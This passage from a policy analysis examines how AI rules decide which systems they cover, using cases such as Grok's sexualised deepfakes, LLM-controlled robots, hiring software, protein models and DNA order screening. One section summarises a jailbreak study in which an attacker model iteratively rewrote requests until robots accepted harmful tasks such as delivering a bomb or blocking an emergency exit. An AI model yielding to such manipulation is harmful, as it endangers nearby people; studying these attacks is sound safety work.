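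The rules already covered the developer in the best-known case of fake nudes in 2026, so this gap does not explain that case. Early that year Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, let users of the social network X make sexualised pictures of real people. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report, mentions fakes of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) puts the total in the millions, including some of minors. That figure is uncertain because any such count depends on which pictures one calls sexual.

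Grok generates both text and images, and xAI almost certainly used far more than 10^23 FLOP to train it, so it should count as general-purpose. X is also a "very large" platform under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, so it has to assess and reduce the risks of its service. But enforcement was weak at the time. The Commission could not yet fine model providers, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown.

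Full enforcement of the rules on models probably wouldn't have prevented the pictures either, even though the rules covered the model. A provider could fulfil all the basic duties and still release a model that undresses people in photographs on request. The duties on systemic risk concern risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and this isn't such a capability, because much smaller and older models have it too.

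### What the EU ban covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July regulation that amended the AI Act, bans AI systems that make child abuse material or non-consensual sexual images. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and it covers systems whose provider's only fault is a lack of adequate safeguards. It applies regardless of a system's compute or generality, so a hobbyist's phone app faces the same test as Grok. Entrevue quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament and one of the ban's architects, as wanting to tackle the technology itself instead of reprimanding platforms.

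That scope rule works far better for this harm than a compute threshold, because a regulator can check directly whether a system undresses people in images. Testing whether a model can produce child abuse material is harder, because making such images is a crime even for testing. The regulation allows these tests where national law does.

The ban covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. The recitals exclude partly nude pictures that show neither. The ban would therefore probably not cover the picture of Busch in a bikini, even though it was one of the pictures that caused the outrage behind the ban. A tool that only edited photographs of women to show them in bikinis might stay on the market, though the women could still use national laws on privacy and on the use of their image.

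It is also unclear how well the safeguards have to work. The recitals suggest measures such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. These must match the state of the art and either prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. If people try to undress someone with a popular app 100,000 times a day and its filters stop 99.9 per cent of the attempts, 100 pictures a day still get through. The law sets no numerical threshold, so somebody will have to decide whether this counts as reliable prevention.

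The ban may not cover people who release only model weights or people who use a generator privately. It applies to AI systems, and a file of weights is usually a model, so someone who uploads a fine-tuned generator without an interface could argue that it isn't a system. But the recitals on how a provider should correct misuse mention open-source releases, which suggests that legislators wanted to include at least some of them. The ban on use applies to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses an app at home to make a fake nude of a classmate is therefore mainly a matter for criminal law.

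Providers must also mark AI-generated pictures in a form that software can read. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that this duty began on the same day for systems on the market before August 2026. It applies to small generators as well as large ones. A mark may help a platform find a fake, but it does little for the person in the picture once classmates or colleagues have seen it.

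### The first enforcement

The Commission first questioned companies through which people find these apps. On the day the ban took effect, it sent requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The requests, sent under the DSA, not the AI Act, asked how the companies assess and address the risk that their services spread such apps. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* points out that such requests can lead to investigations and fines but don't imply that a company has broken the law.

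Starting with app stores and search engines makes sense because there are only a few big ones, whereas a banned app can return under a new name. The makers of the tools seem to have been slower to react. UA.News reports that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU still reachable that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities meant to enforce the Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

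The maximum fine is also much lower for a small operator. It is normally €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, while an undressing site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. That might be enough to close the site if an authority can find its owner, who may not be in the EU.

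Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has concentrated on detecting AI-generated intimate pictures once they are online. Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery* reports that Ofcom is recommending automated detection for certain platforms. One technique, hash matching, converts a known picture into a digital identifier so that a platform can recognise it when somebody uploads it again. This helps a victim whose picture keeps reappearing, but it can't detect a newly generated picture, because no list has an identifier for it yet.

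Before December, the AI Act had no rule aimed at what undressing sites do, and that gap explains part of the harm from them. It can't explain why nine sites were still reachable afterwards.

### Robots that take instructions

EU machinery law applies to robots whatever software controls them. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces the older directive in January 2027. Manufacturers also rely on ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, which ISO revised in 2025. It deals largely with measurable dangers. For example, an arm that works beside people has to stop before it reaches them, or move gently enough that a collision stays below set limits on force and pressure.

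Someone has to decide which spoken instructions a warehouse robot should follow, and limits on contact force don't help with that decision. Suppose a worker tells the robot to put some boxes by a fire exit. The robot can drive slowly, touch nobody, stop whenever someone steps in front of it, and stay within every contact limit while still blocking the exit.

The Machinery Regulation goes a little further. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour, its manufacturer must design it to respond to people appropriately, for example in words or gestures, and to communicate what it plans to do. If the robot announced its plan, the worker might notice the mistake about the fire exit. But this is an ergonomics rule, and it doesn't require the robot to refuse anything. It is also debatable whether a controller that stopped learning before it was sold counts as self-evolving.

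The AI Act could have filled some of this gap, since its rules on high-risk systems include risk management and human oversight. Instead, the European Parliament and Council moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope. The Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act*, describes this as removing overlapping requirements. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. They must cover design, monitoring after sale, and the reporting of serious incidents.

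Even then, a robot's controller may not be covered. The new requirements will apply to high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself the machine. AI that serves only automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. If a conventional sensor cuts the power when somebody comes too close, the manufacturer can argue that a failure of the learned controller endangers nobody. This argument is good for collisions but not for the blocked fire exit, because nothing would trigger the sensor.

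Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) showed in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* that people can talk robots into harmful actions. They attacked three systems whose behaviour depended on a language model: a self-driving model, a wheeled research robot and a commercial robot dog. One language model wrote a request, and another scored how close the robot's answer came to the harmful goal. A further check tested whether the robot could carry out the commands in the answer. The first model then rewrote its request and tried again. The harmful tasks included delivering a bomb and blocking an emergency exit, and the method often succeeded in every trial.

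These were staged demonstrations, and newer models may be harder to fool. The demonstrations still show that a robot can inherit a chatbot's weaknesses. The language model may come under the rules on general-purpose models and the robot under machinery law, without either requiring anyone to test whether the robot carries out a dangerous request.

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a review of policy in the United States, the EU and the UK, concludes that existing rules on industrial robots and autonomous vehicles don't address the full range of risks from robots with modern AI. It recommends mandatory testing and certification. The conclusion seems right about risks from instructions, but less so about collisions, which robot standards already cover in detail. The gap in coverage hasn't yet led to an injury, so the case for wider rules on robots depends on these demonstrations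 and on how fast these robots spread.

### Recommender systems

The DSA covers recommender systems because of what they do on a platform, so a feed that ranks videos by counting views comes under the same articles as one that uses a large neural network. Platforms with larger audiences have stricter duties. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can be designated as very large. It must then assess and reduce the risks from its service, including those from the design of its recommender, and pay for independent audits. A smaller platform mostly has to explain the main criteria behind its recommendations.

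Two platforms could therefore use the same model and have very different duties because one had 44 million users and the other 46 million. Compute thresholds can likewise separate models trained with nearly the same amount of compute. But the number of users is a much better guide to the danger from a recommender than compute is to the danger from a protein model, because a recommender can't do much harm if hardly anyone uses it.

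When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the Commission now also enforces the AI Act's rules on that system. The European Parliament and Council want the Commission to start with the risk assessments and audits that the DSA already requires from the platform. This would apply to Grok, which is part of X. The arrangement avoids duplicate work, but a poor risk assessment could mislead two sets of investigators.

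Harm from recommenders is hard to measure because people partly choose what they watch, and the platforms hold most of the records. If a miserable teenager watches many sad videos, the feed may have caused the misery or merely responded to it. The DSA lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, which may help them tell which happened. The biggest feeds have been under the DSA's strictest duties since 2023, so a lack of coverage can't easily explain any harm they do now.

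### Hiring and credit scoring

The AI Act's high-risk list works in a similar way. It includes AI that evaluates job applicants or a person's creditworthiness, whatever the model's size. A simple statistical model trained on a laptop can therefore be subject to stricter rules than a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The list covers only software that counts as AI, so it excludes a table of points that a clerk fills in by hand.

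How the software learned affects only some details of the rules. According to the European Parliament and Council, developers who train a high-risk model need good data for both training and testing, while those who use AI without training a model need only good test data. Organisations that check high-risk systems must state which techniques they are competent to assess. The official list has separate codes for systems based on explicit knowledge, several kinds of machine learning, systems that learn from their environment and generative AI. If no organisation is competent to assess a system, its developer may have to wait, but the duties still apply.

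The Commission's draft guidance, as Mayer Brown describes it, distinguishes tools by how much they influence a decision. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision. Software that only points a recruiter to relevant information may count as preparatory and be exempt. A tool that checks a job advertisement for discriminatory wording isn't high-risk.

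The distinction is reasonable but easy to blur. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and the software puts 20 at the top of the recruiter's screen. If the recruiter reads only those 20, the software has rejected the other 380, even if its manual describes it as a sorting aid. Under the guidance, this would be high-risk if the classification depended on how the recruiter worked, but the provider decides the tool's purpose before any recruiter uses it.

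Under the draft guidance, a general chatbot also counts as high-risk if its provider advertises it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes them. A provider therefore has a good reason to rule out hiring in its terms. An employer who uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway may take on the provider's duties. Under the amended Act, the original provider wouldn't have to help with the documentation if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so a small company could end up responsible for testing a model it knows almost nothing about.

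None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities:

| What the rules cover | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
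| AI in machinery, now under the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028 |

The sixteen-month delay for hiring and credit scoring systems can have effects that last much longer, because a system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without the new duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they haven't changed, but those for private employers and banks have no such deadline. A company might therefore avoid improving an old tool, even to make it fairer, because the change could bring it under the rules.

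It is unclear how this exemption applies to a model that retrains itself on new data, because retraining changes the model's parameters but arguably not its design. If authorities accept that the design hasn't changed, a scoring system could change a great deal after 2027 and remain exempt.

### A score that measured the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), an American study, shows what such duties might catch. It examined software that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score, and those above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. Using the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, the study compared how ill Black and white patients with the same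 score were.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race as an input. Hospitals had spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatic candidates from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

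The software predicted costs quite accurately, so an ordinary test of accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The mistake was to treat cost as a measure of need. A formula written by hand that used past spending in the same way would have produced a similar bias, and a far larger model trained to predict costs might have reproduced it even more closely. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

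Missing coverage more plausibly explains part of this case than it did for Grok. The comparison was simple for anyone who had the records, and a duty to look for bias might have led the manufacturer to make it years earlier. In the EU, a score that a public health service used to decide who gets care would probably fall under the high-risk list, which requires developers to examine their data for bias. But a developer could do that and still miss the bias, for example by checking only whether the software predicted costs equally well for everyone.

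Finding the bias also required data on patients' race, which European law restricts. The European Parliament and Council now let developers and users of any AI system process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under safeguards such as deleting it afterwards. This permission does not require them to check systems outside the high-risk list for bias.

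## Proposals to widen the rules

The AI Act covers hiring software of any size because legislators put hiring on its high-risk list. Protein design isn't on that list, and people who want the law to cover biological models disagree about how to add them. Some would broaden the existing definitions, while others would use a different test, such as a separate compute threshold for biology or a rule based on how much a company spends.

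ESM3, a protein model, is the obvious test case for the proposals. Its largest version took about 10^24 FLOP to train, and its open version took about 400 times less. A weather model like the hypothetical one in the Commission's guidelines also takes 10^24 FLOP to train, but it can't help anyone make a weapon. A good rule would require someone to check the protein model but not the weather model.

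### Designating one model at a time

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies within EU law that could be combined. The quickest is for the Commission to classify ESM3 as general-purpose, on a broad reading of that term, and then designate it as a model with systemic risk. The decision would apply only to ESM3, so it would not affect the weather model.

The Commission would need evidence that ESM3 has high-impact capabilities. Qureshi and colleagues offer a seven-step "biorisk chain" that runs from intending an attack to releasing a pathogen. They judge that ESM3 could make four steps easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon.

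Small improvements at several steps can substantially raise an attacker's overall chance of success. An attacker with a 50 per cent chance at each of seven independent steps would complete the whole attack 0.8 per cent of the time. Raising the chance to 60 per cent at four of the steps would double this to 1.6 per cent.

But the ratings are subjective, as Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge, and are based on ESM3's documentation rather than experiments. They also apply to the open version of ESM3, and EvolutionaryScale removed viruses from that version's training data. A provider that wanted to contest the designation would probably start there.

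Hopkins prefers general guidance for all biological models and objects more broadly to the Commission deciding case by case. Hopkins argues that a model nobody brings to the Commission's attention would stay unregulated, and that the law would develop one decision at a time, much as case law does.

Case-by-case decisions are also hard to predict if nobody knows the criteria. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models without saying why. The EU would do better, since Annex XIII at least lists what the Commission must consider.

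The broad reading would miss some of the most worrying biological tools because they do just one thing. RAND and CLTR rated only 13 of 57 leading tools red, so one might reply to Hopkins that a regulator could deal with them individually. However, the Commission would first have to classify each one as general-purpose. It could argue that for ESM3, but not plausibly for a tool that only predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity.

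### Rewriting the Commission's guidelines

The Commission could also revise the test for general-purpose models in its guidelines, which currently requires 10^23 FLOP and an output such as text or pictures. Qureshi and colleagues mention dropping the language requirement, making a clear exception to it, or adding a test of generality within one field. The guidelines aren't binding, so the Commission needs nobody else's agreement. It could also act fairly fast, since it put a draft of the current guidelines out for consultation in April 2025 and published the final version on 18 July, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

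Dropping the language requirement would be a mistake. Compute would become the only criterion, and both the largest version of ESM3 and the weather model would meet that criterion. The weather model's developer would then have to rely on the exception for narrow models.

A test of generality within one field might not exclude the weather model either. A model that forecasts rain, wind, air quality and the paths of storms does many tasks within meteorology, much as ESM3 does within protein science. Extending the rules only to models that generate biological sequences would work better, because the weather model would stay outside them without its developer having to argue for its exclusion.

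The exception would also cover a newer protein model with 6 billion parameters. The model card *ESMC 6B* gives its training compute as 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice the threshold. But the open version of ESM3 would remain well below the threshold unless the Commission also lowered it. The largest version of ESM3 would face only the basic paperwork unless the Commission also designated it, so Qureshi and colleagues would like both remedies together.

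Hopkins expects critics to say that wider rules would stifle useful research. She replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties, and that the Act's research exemption leaves room for academic work. Her first point is good, since a typical university model is trained with far less than 10^23 FLOP.

The point about the exemption is less convincing, because the exemption may stop applying once a model is published, in which case it won't protect the universities. If it still applies after publication, the new guidance would leave out many of the models Hopkins worries about.

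### Amending the Act

A more thorough remedy is for legislators to amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not it is general-purpose. The Commission could then designate the open version of ESM3, or a tool that only predicts mutations, without first having to establish that either is general-purpose. It could also consider the weather model, but would struggle to find a reason to designate it.

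Changing Article 51 alone probably wouldn't be enough. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) and the safety duties in Article 55 also refer only to general-purpose models, so both would need new wording. Legislators would also have to decide what to measure a protein model's capabilities against, since the Act's current standard is the most advanced general-purpose models.

Qureshi and colleagues call this remedy robust but warn that legislation takes a long time. The EU did amend the Act in July 2026, but largely to give companies more time, so a proposal to add duties might not be welcome soon. Still, a power to designate would place little burden on developers until the Commission used it, whereas a lower compute threshold would affect every model above it at once.

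### Export controls and the Biotech Act

Qureshi and colleagues also look beyond the AI Act to the EU's dual-use regulation, which controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The regulation covers certain biotechnology items but doesn't list biological AI models. If the EU added them, a European developer might need permission to send a protein model to a laboratory abroad. The weather model would be unaffected unless it was listed too.

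EU export controls would do little about ESM3. Its developer is American, so the model mostly isn't exported from Europe, and the controls wouldn't stop a malicious user inside the EU, as Qureshi and colleagues point out. Permits also work better for files that a company sends to known customers than for files on a public website, where the developer often can't tell who is downloading them.

The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (2025) could require risk assessments for biological models, but the Commission had other priorities when it published the proposal on 16 December 2025. The proposal's opening memorandum describes an industry held back by scarce finance and fragmented rules, and it presents AI mainly as an opportunity for developing medicines. It also warns of misuse, but the gap it identifies is in national rules on screening products such as the synthetic DNA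 of dangerous pathogens. Screening could stop someone from obtaining a dangerous design in physical form without placing any duty on the developer of the model that produced it.

The proposal is still before the European Parliament, where the committees on public health and on industry lead the work, according to EU Reporter's *ENVI opinion signals early resistance to Biotech Act SPC extension*. The Spanish industry association AseBio (2026) reports that the two members of Parliament in charge of the proposal presented their text on 16 June 2026. Its chapters include one on AI and data as "enablers" of biotechnology and another on biodefence and preventing misuse. A duty on biological models would fit most naturally in the misuse chapter.

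National governments have agreed a position on a companion directive, but The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul* describes it as dealing with genetically modified micro-organisms and organ processing. Legislators may get another chance to widen the rules, since the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) expected the Commission to propose a second Biotech Act, on industrial biotechnology, later that year.

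### Separate thresholds for each field

American lawmakers could revive an idea from President Biden's rescinded order and set a separate compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models. They have opportunities at both the state and federal levels. ARI counts three states that have enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks. Congress is considering several bills, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published suggestions. The biological threshold would cover ESMC 6B and the largest version of ESM3, but not ESM3's open version. The weather model would still fall below the general threshold.

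In a field where compute predicts ability, a regulator could set a compute threshold by experiment. It would give models of increasing size a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, measure how much compute they need to succeed, and set the threshold somewhat lower. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could roughly estimate a new language model's abilities from the resources that went into it while developers improved these models mainly through larger initial training runs. Caputo already saw growing evidence that this period was ending.

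Biology probably never had such a period, because data seems to matter more there than compute. Suppose 30 of 1,000 biological models are dangerous, and that they are no more likely than the others to use a lot of compute. A threshold that covers the 100 largest models would then cover about 3 of the dangerous ones. To cover 27 of them, it would have to cover about 900 models, nearly all of them harmless. Compute may be a somewhat better guide to danger than this, but if it is still a weak one, any threshold will either miss many dangerous models or cover many harmless ones.

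Adding a condition about training data would help more than changing the compute threshold. A law could cover any model above a very low compute threshold if its developer trained it on data from viruses that infect people. The open version of ESM3 would probably still not be covered, but someone who fine-tuned it on data from those viruses should then be subject to the law.

Lawmakers would still have to define the field carefully. Biden's order applied its lower threshold to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A developer might keep all the viral genomes in the training data but add enough English text that the higher general threshold applied instead. Applying the lower threshold to any model trained on sequences from certain pathogens, whatever their share of the data, would prevent this.

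### Triggers based on measured capability

A law could decide which models to cover by testing what they can do, instead of using stand-ins such as compute. For instance, a developer might take on safety duties if its model designed working versions of a harmless virus in more than a set share of attempts. The weather model would score zero. Nobody knows how ESM3 would score, and testing it would be useful even without such a law.

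*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives several reasons against basing a law's coverage on dangerous capabilities. Experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. The properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Since one purpose of regulation is to learn about the dangers, a law that applied only after somebody had demonstrated them would start too late, and it would give developers a reason not to look for them.

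Ball and Ramakrishnan have the most advanced general models in mind, and their doubts about measurement apply less to protein models, because it is easier to say what a dangerous protein model would do than to decide whether a chatbot tends to deceive people. But the incentive not to test may be an even bigger problem in biology. A university laboratory that never tested its model would never trigger the law, and unlike OpenAI, it has no safety team that would test the model anyway.

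A law could avoid this problem by requiring some checks before anyone knows the results. Every developer of a biological model would have to answer a few questions about its training data and purpose, but the weather model's developer would not. RAND's planned risk calculator could be used for this first step. A worrying answer would lead to a proper test, and only a bad result would lead to restrictions.

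Somebody would have to pay for the proper tests, which involve making and testing proteins in a laboratory and can take weeks. A university can train a small protein model in a few hours on one chip. If the university had to pay for the tests, they might cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

If a test cost $50,000 (an invented figure) and the questions picked out 5 per cent of the 1,174 models in Epoch AI's survey that aren't frontier language models, testing those 59 or so would cost about $3 million. Testing all 1,174 would cost nearly $59 million. A government could easily afford $3 million, but $50,000 could be a large part of a research group's budget. A public testing centre would also be safer, because many universities don't have a laboratory that could handle a design that turned out to be dangerous.

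This arrangement depends on honest answers to the first questions and on good tests, which don't exist yet for most biological risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider a capability trigger for developers whose systems clearly show highly dangerous abilities, but they would want lawmakers to write it cautiously.

### Rules on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. As an illustration, they offer a clause that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Legislators could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute.

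The main argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is that the leading companies change much more slowly than their models. OpenAI's o1-mini was a small model that did better than many frontier models in maths and coding, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. A compute threshold at that level would have missed it, but a rule that applied to OpenAI as a company would have covered it.

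Another proposal would require large developers to report regularly on new dangerous capabilities in any model they are training, storing or deploying. Nobody would then have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The rule would also cover distilled models and unreleased models, both of which can escape other rules. Spending is a better measure of a developer's size than revenue, which the American state laws use, because it would cover a rich start-up with few customers.

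The rule could also apply to a large company's protein models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose best model is a skilled agent without dangerous biological data, and whose weaker model has such data. The two could be dangerous together. A company that makes both a leading language model and a leading protein model, as Google DeepMind does, is in a somewhat similar position. The rule would also cover a weather model from the same company, but the company would have little to report about it.

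The rule would not cover ESM3, whose largest training run probably cost millions of dollars, not a billion. It would not cover even a drug company that spent $2 billion a year on protein models, because the sample clause counts only work towards models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The clause therefore reintroduces the generality test by applying it to budgets.

Companies might split themselves up to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that a split would be obvious.

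They have no comparable answer for small developers. They concede that dangerous abilities may spread to many models behind the frontier, and that they don't have a "very good answer" for that case. If a manageable number of firms made the dangerous models, a second rule on developers might work. Otherwise they suggest making society more resilient, and they worry that strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty.

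Ball and Ramakrishnan treat this as a problem for the future, but it already exists in biology, where universities all over the world build the models. Their comparison with other industries also suggests a different kind of rule for biology. They argue that American law regulates banks largely as companies because a bank's later mistakes can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. It regulates medicines one by one because what a manufacturer does after shipping a medicine normally doesn't make it riskier. A protein model with open weights is more like a medicine, because its developer's conduct hardly affects its risk once it is public. It should therefore be checked before release.

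### NIST's overlays for types of system

NIST, the US standards agency, is writing separate guidance for different types of AI system. Each set of guidance is an overlay, which takes security and privacy measures from NIST's catalogue for computer systems, SP 800-53, and adapts them to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: language-model assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and security for developers.

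Despite the project's title, the overlays also cover less capable systems, and one of the project's examples is a program that sorts job applications. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 because an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The work is behind schedule. NIST originally hoped to publish a first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish the first drafts in the quarter ending in June and the final versions in 2027, if it had the resources. On 20 October 2026, the project page still listed only a concept paper and the outline for predictive systems.

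That outline has an advantage over the aviation standards because it covers models that their owners keep updating. In one example, a company uses a model to predict when its machines will fail, then updates the model with data on the repairs they needed. The overlay would recommend measures for training, deployment and maintenance, such as giving each person and program only the access they need. An electricity company that used a weather model to forecast demand could follow much the same advice.

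But the overlays deal with security, meaning the protection of information from theft, tampering and loss of access. A hiring program could follow every recommendation and still reject good applicants from one ethnic group. ESM3 is a generative model, but NIST's generative overlay is for language-model assistants. The overlay for developers might help EvolutionaryScale protect its larger models from theft, but it could hardly protect the open version, which anyone may copy. The list also has no separate overlay for image generators or robots.

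The overlays are voluntary, and organisations can choose which suggestions to adopt. They therefore wouldn't burden the weather model's developer, but they also wouldn't require anyone to check a protein model.

### The proposals and the two errors

Each proposal would still leave out some dangerous models, and most would bring in some harmless ones:

| Proposal | Dangerous models it would still miss | Harmless models it would bring in |
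|---|---|---|
| Designate single models under the present Act | Tools with one narrow function, and models nobody brings to the Commission's attention | Almost none |
| Drop the language requirement from the guidelines | Models below 10^23 FLOP | Large weather and chess models, unless they count as too narrow |
| Make an exception in the guidelines for biological sequences | Models below 10^23 FLOP | Large protein models with no dangerous uses |
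| Amend the Act to allow direct designation | Models the Commission overlooks | Few, if the Commission chooses well |
| Add biological models to the export control list | Models that people use inside the EU or download from elsewhere | Ordinary research models, if the list is broad |
| Add duties on models to the Biotech Act | Models outside biotechnology | Ordinary medical models, if the duties are broad |
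| Set a compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biology | Small models trained on pathogen data | Large protein models with no dangerous uses |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Models with dangers that no test measures | Many at the stage of a few questions, few after that |
| Regulate developers that spend over $1 billion | Everything from universities and small companies | A large company's harmless models, at little cost |
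| Publish NIST's voluntary overlays | Any model whose developer ignores them, and dangers other than poor security | None |

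## Controls that apply whatever the model

A protein model can be exempt from every rule on AI, but its designs are only computer files until somebody makes them in a laboratory, which usually requires DNA from a specialised company. A government can regulate the sale of DNA without knowing which model produced a design or how much compute was used to train that model. It can also control dangerous data and laboratory work without classifying models.

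### Screening DNA orders

To make a protein designed with ESM3, a user converts its amino acid sequence into a DNA sequence and orders the DNA from a supplier. Before making the DNA, a supplier that screens its orders compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want it. A vaccine laboratory may need part of a dangerous virus, so a match is only a reason to ask more questions.

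Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 harmless orders a year and its screening software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. If each flagged order takes half an hour to clear, staff spend 500 hours a year on false alarms, about a third of one person's working time. These numbers are invented, but at similar rates, screening costs far less than testing every biological model in a laboratory.

This comparison can miss new designs, as can filters on a protein model's output. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a team at Microsoft used AI-designed sequences to expose weaknesses in screening software, which developers then improved. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls fixed lists insufficient once people can easily design new organisms.

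The alternative is to check what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that an American standard would require this from 13 October, but that the government still hadn't issued the promised guidance by 2 October. Predicting function is as hard for a DNA supplier as for the developer of a protein model, but the supplier can at least question the customer and hold back the DNA until it gets a good answer.

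### What is voluntary and what is law

Companies have voluntarily screened nucleic acid orders for years. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that after researchers made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, private groups developed screening software. Suppliers formed an industry consortium in 2009. A voluntary scheme is weak because a careful supplier can lose business to one that saves money by not screening.

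In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking American legislators to require screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders (text in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The signatories call the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed" and argue that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. They also want suppliers to record every order, so that investigators can trace a threat even if no single sequence looked suspicious.

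Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reports that the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed the AI companies' letter asking for rules on DNA manufacturing. The request therefore came partly from companies that would have to follow the rules. On 24 June, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted the letter when it wrote to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, about the same risks.

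The White House issued a new DNA screening policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November. It applies to anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research. A 2024 framework had already made screening a condition of such funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, but it relied largely on suppliers' own word that they complied. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the new policy adds verification and penalties.

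Under NSTM-6, funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA and RNA) with software that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

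It also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. A new machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Offline screening may become easier. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* mentions a start-up, Radical Numerics, that says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens offline.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* article, reports several objections from biosecurity experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy doesn't apply to the many synthesizers already in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could split an order among several suppliers, in pieces too short to require screening. The records that the June letter's signatories want would help, but only if someone compared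 them across suppliers.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier, which is the larger gap. A supplier with both publicly funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen them all, but one with only private customers has little reason to start screening. NIST may also not get the money for its new tasks, and a later president could revise the policy.

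Congress could close the gap with a law. Mint reports that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require all sellers to screen orders and customers unless the material is clearly harmless. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027.

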